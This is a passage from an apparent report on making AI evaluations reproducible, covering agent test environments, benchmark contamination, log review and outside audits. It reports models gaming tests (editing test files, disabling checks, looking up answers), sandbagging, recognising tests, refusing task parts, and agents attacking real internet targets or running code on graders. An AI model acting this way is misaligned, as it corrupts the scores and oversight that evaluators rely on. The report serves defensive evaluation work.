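This lets a small team explore hundreds of situations without writing every line of dialogue or building working tools. But no two models take quite the same test, because the auditor's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies. Seah and colleagues avoided a similar problem when comparing languages. Some of the datasets they drew on used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, which could return different results each time, so they wrote fixed tools by hand instead.

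Organisations that want comparable results from such a tool would need to use the same versions of the auditor and the judge and the same starting descriptions. They would also need to repeat each situation many times, so that the auditor's choices average out. Another laboratory can check the judge by grading saved conversations again, but it can't use them to put a new model through exactly the same test, because the new model might reply differently at the first step.

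People need to check the auditor separately from the judge. If the auditor never gave the tested model a believable reason to lie, a low deception score is weak evidence that the model is honest, even if the judge graded the conversation correctly.

People also need to read some of the conversations that the judge considered harmless. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 conversations, and people confirm that 15 of them are harmful. If people also read a random 100 of the other 980 and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of those 980 could still be harmful, so the true total could be anywhere from 15 to about 44.

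## Tests of agents: tools, environments and unintended shortcuts

A laboratory can share a list of questions as a single file, but to share a test of an agent, it also has to share a working environment with the right files, tools, network rules, and limits on time and tokens. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* counts the tool interfaces and the environment's starting state as part of the test's input. The recipient has to restore that state before every run because agents change the environment as they work.

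### One task from set-up to teardown

Suppose an agent's task is to repair a small program that calculates taxi fares. The fare should be 3 dollars plus 2 dollars per kilometre, but the program adds the 3 dollars twice.

The evaluation software first starts a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. It creates the container from a saved image, which holds the basic system files, a particular version of Python and the faulty program. It then applies the network rules and sends the model its instructions.

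The scaffold runs each of the model's commands inside the container until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, tokens, time or money.

The software then copies a set of tests into the container and runs them. One test might check that a 10-kilometre trip costs 23 dollars. If every test passes, the agent scores 1. Adding the tests only at this stage stops the agent from reading or changing them.

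Finally, the software saves the log and deletes the container, so the next run starts from the original image. If an evaluator reused the container, the next agent would find the program already repaired.

A second laboratory could get a different score even with the same model and scaffold. A newer version of Python might break one of the tests. A slower computer would complete fewer steps within a 30-minute time limit, whereas a token limit allows the same amount of text on any machine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that when time limits cut runs short, small gains in efficiency can make a large difference to accuracy.

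### Packaging a task for another organisation

METR published an early common format, the Task Standard, in 2024. It defines each family of tasks in a Python file with functions that prepare the container, supply the instructions, specify whether the agent may use the internet, and score the result. Harbor, a newer program from the developers of Terminal-Bench, keeps each task in a folder with the instructions, a container definition, the tests, a reference solution and a settings file. A recipient can run the reference solution first, and if it fails the tests, something is wrong with the environment.

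METR has since moved to Inspect, which can also run tasks in containers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, use Inspect too.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one set-up in enough detail to copy most of it. The agent was tested on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which it has to find a hidden string called a flag. It worked in a container with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and could run Bash commands and Python code. It had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with no limit on time, actions or guesses at the flag. If another laboratory allowed only one guess, its test would be harder, even though it would also be called Cybench.

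A package can't include everything a task depends on. If a container's build recipe installs the latest version of a program, a container built in June may differ from one built in March. Sharing the finished image prevents this, but it can't preserve a website that the task relies on. CORE-Bench lost a task when the task's data disappeared from the web.

### The 2025 cybersecurity exercise

The joint exercise on fraud and data leaks had a second strand on cybersecurity. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

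Seah and colleagues report that the institutes tested two open models, which they call E and F, on Cybench and the 79 easier challenges of Intercode. The institutes started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task, then each changed different settings. The exercise therefore shows how sensitive the scores were to those settings, but gives little evidence of whether the institutes would have got the same result from the same test.

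Changing the prompt did not help. On Intercode, model E scored 67.5% with the original prompt, 62.0% with instructions to reason in more detail and 62.8% with a worked example. Model F scored 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% with the same three prompts. The largest drops are a little over twice their standard error, as estimated from the variation in scores between attempts, but a statistical analysis of all the results found no clear effect of the prompt. The differences were smaller on Cybench, where both models scored about 10% or less.

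Temperature mattered for one model, E. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, E tried more than twice as many different commands on Intercode, but its score fell by about 39%. The exercise's closing list of findings attributes this decline to model F, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results show it for E.

Raising the token limit does not always help an agent that runs out of tokens. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely raised its score because it mostly repeated itself. Stronger models may well make better use of a higher limit, as they did on AISI's cyber ranges.

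The institutes also removed the Python tool from the scaffold but left Python in the container, so the agents ran it from the command line. A protocol that bans a tool therefore has to specify what is installed in the environment as well as what the scaffold provides.

Faults in the virtual machines, the simulated computers the agents worked on, were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of model F's. In one task, which both models failed all ten times, an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

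These faults make it hard to say how far apart the models were. If E scored roughly 67.5% and F 56.5%, leaving out the failed attempts with faults would raise their scores to about 70% and 68%, shrinking E's lead from 11 points to 2. If all those attempts had succeeded without the faults, F would lead by 74% to 72%. That is an extreme assumption, because the search shows only that a fault occurred, and agents could still solve these tasks in other ways. Leaving out only the failed attempts with faults also favours the model that had more of them. Dropping each faulty task for both models would be fairer.

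### How agents score without solving the task

An agent can also get a higher score than it should. CAISI searched its old logs for cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition doesn't require the model to know it is breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

| Test | What agents did | Share of logs in which this produced a successful solution |
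|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that already contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code or wrote special code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the target server without using the specified security flaw | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, and they average over several models. According to CAISI, all five cases in the third row came from one model, o4-mini. It attempted 498 tasks, so these cases added one percentage point to its score and nothing to the scores of the other four models. A one-point change is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

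Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess flags on Cybench, but no guess succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't work because the software restores those files before grading. An evaluator who left out that step would have given the agents credit for the edits.

Internet access can have a larger effect than these figures suggest. CAISI's *Background* cites work by Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

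More recent models also try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined did so on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate can't be compared with CAISI's figures, which count only successful cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

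It is reasonable to count a success that an agent achieved through a shortcut if the same shortcut would work outside the test, though some people argue that every success should count. For example, a real attacker can download a program's source code, so CAISI now allows agents to do so on CVE-Bench. But a walkthrough of an old challenge would not help an attacker break into a system that nobody has broken into before.

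### Finding shortcuts in the logs

Evaluators can see how an agent got its score by reading a log of every command and reply, but the log of a single attempt may run to millions of tokens. They therefore use language models to search the logs and have people check what the models find.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes one such system. Three reviewing models each receive the log, the score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. CAISI averages the scores, and the figures above include only cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked each case of successful cheating.

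The human check matters because successful cheating is rare. Suppose it occurs in 3 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewing model catches all three but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. About 20 of the 23 flagged runs will be honest. CAISI deliberately started with reviewing models that flagged too much, so that people would miss fewer real cases and could dismiss the false alarms. Giving the models the intended solution made them considerably more accurate.

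Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, set out a broader procedure. Evaluators decide what they want to learn, organise the logs, and read some of them before writing a precise question. They then build a scanner, which is a program or model that searches the logs for particular behaviour. They check the scanner against human labels and analyse its results statistically. People also need to check some of the logs that the scanner did not flag, as they do with other model graders. Successful runs with suspiciously few steps are a good place to look for shortcuts.

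In the researchers' own example, Cybench scores were unexpectedly low, and they found in the logs that agents had sometimes refused to do parts of a task. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they wrote a scanner that sorted each attempt into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Without this check, a reader could have mistaken refusals for a lack of skill.

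Asking an agent whether it cheated is not enough. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead traces each value in an agent's answer to its source, such as the output of a command, a file the agent read or text it typed itself. A correct answer that the agent typed without calculating it is suspicious, even if the agent never admits to cheating. This method suits tasks with definite values better than tasks such as designing a website.

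Evaluators also need to separate attempted cheating from successful cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives each of 1,300 runs on long software tasks a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of about 0.3 marks a first questionable action, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate way around the checks. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses the same thresholds but counts an exploit as successful only if the agent also got credit for the task. If nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the benchmark score.

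When evaluators find that a model has solved tasks by cheating, they have to decide how to score those tasks. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if the 20 count as successes, 56% if they count as failures and 58.3% if the evaluator discards them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cases of cheating when they are rare and automatically failing them when they are common. Under either rule, evaluators would still need to rerun the 20 tasks with the loophole closed to learn how many the model could have solved without cheating.

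Log analysis can also raise scores by exposing faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent has to follow a company policy. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 score (the share of tasks an agent solves on all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents averaged less than 2% on the faulty tasks.

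The corrected figure could be somewhat too high. The researchers began by looking at tasks that agents almost always failed, so they may have missed faults that let agents pass too easily. They did check the automatic results by hand, and they hid the original scores from the models that judged the logs.

They also looked at 13 of the remaining tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

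Evaluators should fix known faults in their tests, but they also need to read logs because they can't foresee every route an agent will take. Critics say that evaluators should build better tests instead, because reading logs is expensive and the reviewing models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. That seems right for a new test, where a single faulty task can affect every model, but the money might be better spent on more tasks once a test's faults are well known.

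### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The same model may behave differently in two laboratories' environments if only one is recognisable as a test. In that one, it might refuse harmful requests more often or deliberately perform badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite an example in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty.

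Clues that an agent is being tested can be accidental. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, and Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. A laboratory that stored the same test in a folder with another name would have removed the clue without meaning to. Prompts can also differ in the situation they suggest. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench warned agents that they would "fail the interview" if they looked up certain information, which suggests an interview rather than an ordinary work request.

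Evaluators can search the logs for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay", but programmers write "test" all the time, so people have to read the context. Finding no such words proves little, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Evaluators learn more by running the same tasks with and without the clues that suggest a test. If a model carries out 30% of harmful requests when the folder is called "benchmark" and 45% when it isn't, two laboratories with different folder names can't compare their scores. Laboratories should publish the full environment, including error messages, so that others can look for these differences.

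A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. If it mistakes a real system for part of a simulation, it may do things there that it would otherwise refuse to do.

### Agents outside their test boundaries in 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

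AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which was common practice for testing what a model can do. The agents had therefore not broken out of their sandbox. AISI had not told them which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake only partly explains their behaviour.

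A different fault affected tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular meant to keep its tests offline and told the models they had no internet access, but misconfigured the environment. One model attacked a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also ran the environments involved in incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. When several developers rely on one evaluator, a single mistake can affect tests of all their models.

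In AISI's tests, some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Deleting a container doesn't remove what an agent has put on the internet, so those runs started from different states and their scores were not independent.

AISI has since begun adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and make extra checks that the intended solution works. CAISI had already decided to run coding tests fully offline, and to limit internet access in cybersecurity tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, including isolation, passwords, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* promises a paper on running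 such tests securely. The Record quoted a critic who said outsiders couldn't verify anything in the company's account.

Given these failures, a shared protocol for agent tests should specify at least the following.

| Part of the isolation | What the protocol should say |
|---|---|
| Network | No access by default, and a list of permitted sites where a task needs them |
| Separation | How the sandbox keeps the agent away from the grader, other runs and the evaluator's own systems |
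| Targets | Fictional names and addresses that cannot belong to anyone real |
| Passwords and keys | Only those the task needs, valid only inside the test |
| Rules for the agent | What it may attack, what it may use the internet for, and what is out of bounds |
| Check before each batch | The reference solution works, and forbidden sites are unreachable from inside the sandbox |
| Monitoring | Who or what watches the run, and which actions stop it |
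| Clean-up and reporting | How to find anything left outside the sandbox, and whom to tell |

Separating the grader from the agent needs particular care. In an early version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. Once an agent can do this, the evaluator can't trust the score, even if the agent never touches anything outside the laboratory.

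Recording the result of the network check in each log would help outsiders verify it and compare scores. CAISI learned that other organisations were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access only by reading their published logs, because the test's documentation didn't state a clear preference. Evaluators who start restricting the network may get lower scores than before, as Scale AI did when it blocked one site, so they should label the results as a new version of the test.

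## Sharing a test without spoiling it

Other organisations can check a test's questions and grading only if they can see them. But once a test is public, its questions and answers can enter the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. Some tests also contain material that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

### How contamination raises scores

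A model that has seen an item in training may remember the answer instead of working it out. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. The figure of 100 therefore probably doesn't apply to commercial models.

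Rewording doesn't always remove the advantage. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on a private fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Knowing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and the gain was about the same on paraphrased tasks. These models had learned short facts, which are useful however the question is worded, whereas the MATH models had memorised whole solutions.

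Contamination may matter less to someone who only wants to rank models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of four tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has seen about the same amount of a test, all the scores rise together. A buyer could still use those scores to pick the best model, but a government using them to judge what that model can do would overestimate its abilities.

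Those models date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and newer ones may differ more in how much they have seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

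When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh, because ERNIE would have solved some of those items anyway. It would still have come first if it could have earned about 70% of the lost points without seeing the answers. Its lead is therefore unreliable, but it is not necessarily the worst of the four.

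### How evaluators detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a test is to search its training text for the test items, but few outsiders have access to that text, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. Publishers can also put a canary string, a unique code, in a test's files. A model that can reproduce the code was probably trained on the files, but this check can miss models trained on copies of the questions that don't include the code.

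Other methods check whether the exact wording of a test item is unusually predictable to a model. They work best at detecting contamination from training that teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so the model can learn from a test item without the item's wording becoming more predictable, as *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined ten detection methods and concluded that reinforcement learning can also conceal earlier contamination.

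An evaluator who has only a model's answers can check whether it was trained on the test by comparing its scores on original and reworded items. But rewording can make items harder even for clean models, which have not seen the test. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's score gap from the gap of the model being checked. Their method detected most of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the original items, but none of those trained on the paraphrases. Comparing scores on the paraphrases and on newly written items detected those models too.

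Evaluators can look for knowledge that an agent shouldn't have. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the instructions for a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, writing a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions don't mention them. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A model grader made these judgements, so some may be wrong.

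### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty items and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

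| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function name that the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests check repairs to three |
| Other | 5.1% | Various |

OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the test. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

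Contamination also helps a model more when test items are faulty. A model trained on the official fix may produce the function name that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorised a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the description didn't mention it.

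OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identifier. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 problems each model had seen, so nobody can use the audit to correct old scores.

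Anyone can check OpenAI's examples of faulty tests, because the problems, tests and official repairs are public. A private test would be harder to train on, but outsiders couldn't audit it like this.

### What each way of hiding a test costs

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Private test | Developers can't find the items online | Only the owner can rerun the test or look for faulty items |
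| Public sample, hidden remainder | A much lower hidden score exposes contamination | Outsiders can rerun only the public part |
| Regularly replaced items | New items didn't exist when the developer trained the model | Organisations that test at different times get different items |
| Trusted body that tests submitted models | Every model gets the same hidden items | Others have to trust one body's runs |
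| Agreement not to log prompts | An evaluator can use a private test on a developer's servers | Outsiders still can't see the test, and the evaluator can't easily confirm that the developer kept its promise |

A private test may not stay private once an evaluator uses it on a closed model, because the developer's servers receive every question in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out. The UK AI Security Institute therefore wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its prompts. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate a computer screen, allows private testing only on hosts that can promise to restrict their use of the data or not to keep it.

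*Double Blind Evals* proposes a technical safeguard that lets a developer and an evaluator run a test without either having to show the other its material. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions to an enclave, which is a part of a computer that hardware encryption shields from outside access. An evaluator still can't use this method without the developer's cooperation.

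Keeping a test secret also does little to stop selective reporting. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that a developer can still try many versions of a model in private and report only the favourable results.

With a partly public test, the size of the hidden part matters. Suppose a publisher randomly divides 500 items into 400 public and 100 hidden ones, and a model scores 80% on the public part and 70% on the hidden part. The standard error of the gap is

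√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 5 percentage points,

so the ten-point gap is only two standard errors. With 250 items in each part, it would be 2.6. ISED, Canada's industry department, gives another reason to hide a large share: developers can use the public items to generate similar ones for training.

Regularly replacing a test's items lets outsiders look for faults in the old ones without spoiling the current ones, but only after a delay. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a bank of sealed items that the operators renew continually and publish later. Two organisations that want to compare results would have to use the same edition, and test only models trained before its release.

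Two organisations that hold the same hidden test can show that they used the same version by publishing a hash of its files. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests a cryptographic commitment of this kind for confidential test material. The organisations should add a long random string to the files before hashing them, because otherwise someone could guess a short question and use the hash to confirm the guess.

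Hiding a test also limits what evaluators can put in a common record of their runs, because full logs contain the test items. CAISI suggests publishing logs for only a representative subset of tasks. It also suggests sharing solutions only on request, so that they are less likely to end up in training data.

### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST is the trusted body in its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations can supply the hidden data as well as the models. Data providers submit a task with an original dataset that others can't access, and learn how leading models perform on it.

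NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of an unnamed example model. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Task | Trials | Metric | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a measurement of a quantum device shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Judge from an image whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
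| Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genetics result shows how hidden data can make a score hard to interpret. The metric gives equal weight to two error rates, one for accepting wrong variants and one for rejecting right ones. If it is their plain average, as its name suggests, guessing would score 0.5, and the example model did slightly worse than that. The model may misread the images in a consistent way, or the prompt or the expert labels may be faulty. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see the images.

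NIST can repeat the test, and the data provider could run an open model on its own copy of the data. Other laboratories can read the test plan and the metric but can't reproduce the score.

NIST plans four phases, without fixed dates. In the first, it will accept very few additional tests and models while it improves its procedures. The second will add kinds of tasks, the third will greatly increase the number of tests and models, and the fourth will continue that growth as needs change. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. It also warns that, with so few datasets, a model's results may not carry over to other tasks.

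### Tests that are dangerous to publish

When a test covers biological weapons or cyberattacks, making instructions for a weapon public is a bigger worry than contamination, because nobody can take the instructions back, whereas a publisher can replace a test that developers have trained on.

ISED argues that evaluators shouldn't publish datasets with detailed questions and answers on such subjects. They should instead explain how they created and checked the dataset, and describe its contents, perhaps with invented examples. After careful vetting, they could share the real items with people who need them for a legitimate purpose. ISED recommends a similar approach to methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

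Under this arrangement, a second government institute could reproduce a result even though the public couldn't. Every institute that receives the test items has to protect them. The UK AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups that can access only what they need, and uses code names for companies and for tests of unreleased models.

Keeping a test secret can also hide bad questions. Scale AI and CAISI, which has since been renamed CAISSI, developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop reported that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them, but readers can't check whether any of the expected answers are wrong. A review by another institute with access to the questions would be stronger evidence of their quality than a public description of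 how Scale prepared them.

### Who repairs shared tests

Public tests need maintenance too. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, which then had more than 70 evaluations. Volunteers did much of the work of adding new ones, working for five weeks at a time in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. They often had to work from incomplete papers and faulty original code.

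Before accepting an evaluation, the maintainers ran leading models on part of it and checked that the scores were within 5% of the published ones. Larger gaps were fairly common, because researchers often hadn't published settings such as the temperature. To save money, contributors often tested only 10% to 20% of the items or spent at most $100. If the limit means five percentage points, a model with a true score of 60% would fail the check by chance more than a quarter of the time on a sample of 100 items, even if the code were perfect.

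Whenever someone updated an evaluation, the maintainers had to repeat their manual tests, which they hoped to automate. The UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance, and the charity Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved. Anyone else can report faults and upload logs that show them. People who write new evaluations can list them in a register that links to their code. This should reduce the maintainers' work, but repairs to a listed evaluation will presumably depend on whoever wrote it.

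A fault in shared software can affect every organisation that installs it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the LM Evaluation Harness scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%, because of an error in the grading code. They worked with the developers to fix it, and warned that some mathematics scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. Maintainers can catch such errors by grading the reference answers before they test any model. The owner of a private test can do the same, but must find any remaining faults without the public's help.

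## Who runs the test, with what access and at whose cost

A developer can test its model for months before anyone outside the company sees it, but it also profits from good results. An outside evaluator has less reason to overstate the model's performance, but the developer decides how much time the evaluator gets, which version it tests and what information it receives. These conditions can change a score, just as prompts and scaffolds can.

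### The developers' case

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the leading AI developers that belong to the Forum treat outside tests as a supplement to internal ones, not a replacement. Internal teams know how they built the model, and few outside organisations can test one rigorously and securely. Outside testers also use such different methods that their results are hard to compare.

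Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss, it wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the equipment and skill for this. OpenAI therefore did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the final procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting the other recommendations.

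Developers also worry about secrecy. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, found security gaps in outside evaluators' access to new models and no common framework for that access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The isolation failures at the testing company Irregular gave developers another reason for caution. The Forum wants evaluators to receive only the information they need.

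According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test the same safety claim by their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Only the first can show that a score is reproducible, and only if the outsider reruns the test instead of just reviewing the method. An outsider who uses other methods gets a different score, but can still find out whether the developer's conclusion holds.

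Rerunning everything is expensive, so the Forum says assessors more commonly repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it can miss a large error. If a faulty scaffold caused a dangerous model to score far below the threshold, and everyone expected a low score, nobody would choose that result for a rerun. Assessors could also rerun a few randomly chosen results to guard against this.

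### The case for deeper outside checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, much as auditors check company accounts. It argues that publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret and many other details need an expert to interpret them. It also points out that other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

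Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct test result can still mislead. An auditor might find that a company's best-known model is safe, while the company uses a version with fewer safeguards internally. Or the company might change the system prompt, a filter or the available tools after the test, so that customers use something the auditor never examined. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

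They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, its reasoning, safeguards on and off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
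| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Careless testing, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
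| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

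AAL-2 matters most for reproducibility, because its auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations. They also check statistically that the model they tested is the one customers use. A larger sample is much more likely to include a wrong result. If a developer reports 40 evaluations and four are wrong, auditors who rerun ten at random have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and those who rerun 20 have a 95% chance. These figures don't apply if the developer chooses the sample.

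Outsiders can also apply one method to several companies, which no developer can easily do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes one assessment process that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but couldn't make these operations very hard to shut down. If each company had written its own report, they would probably have defined the risk differently.

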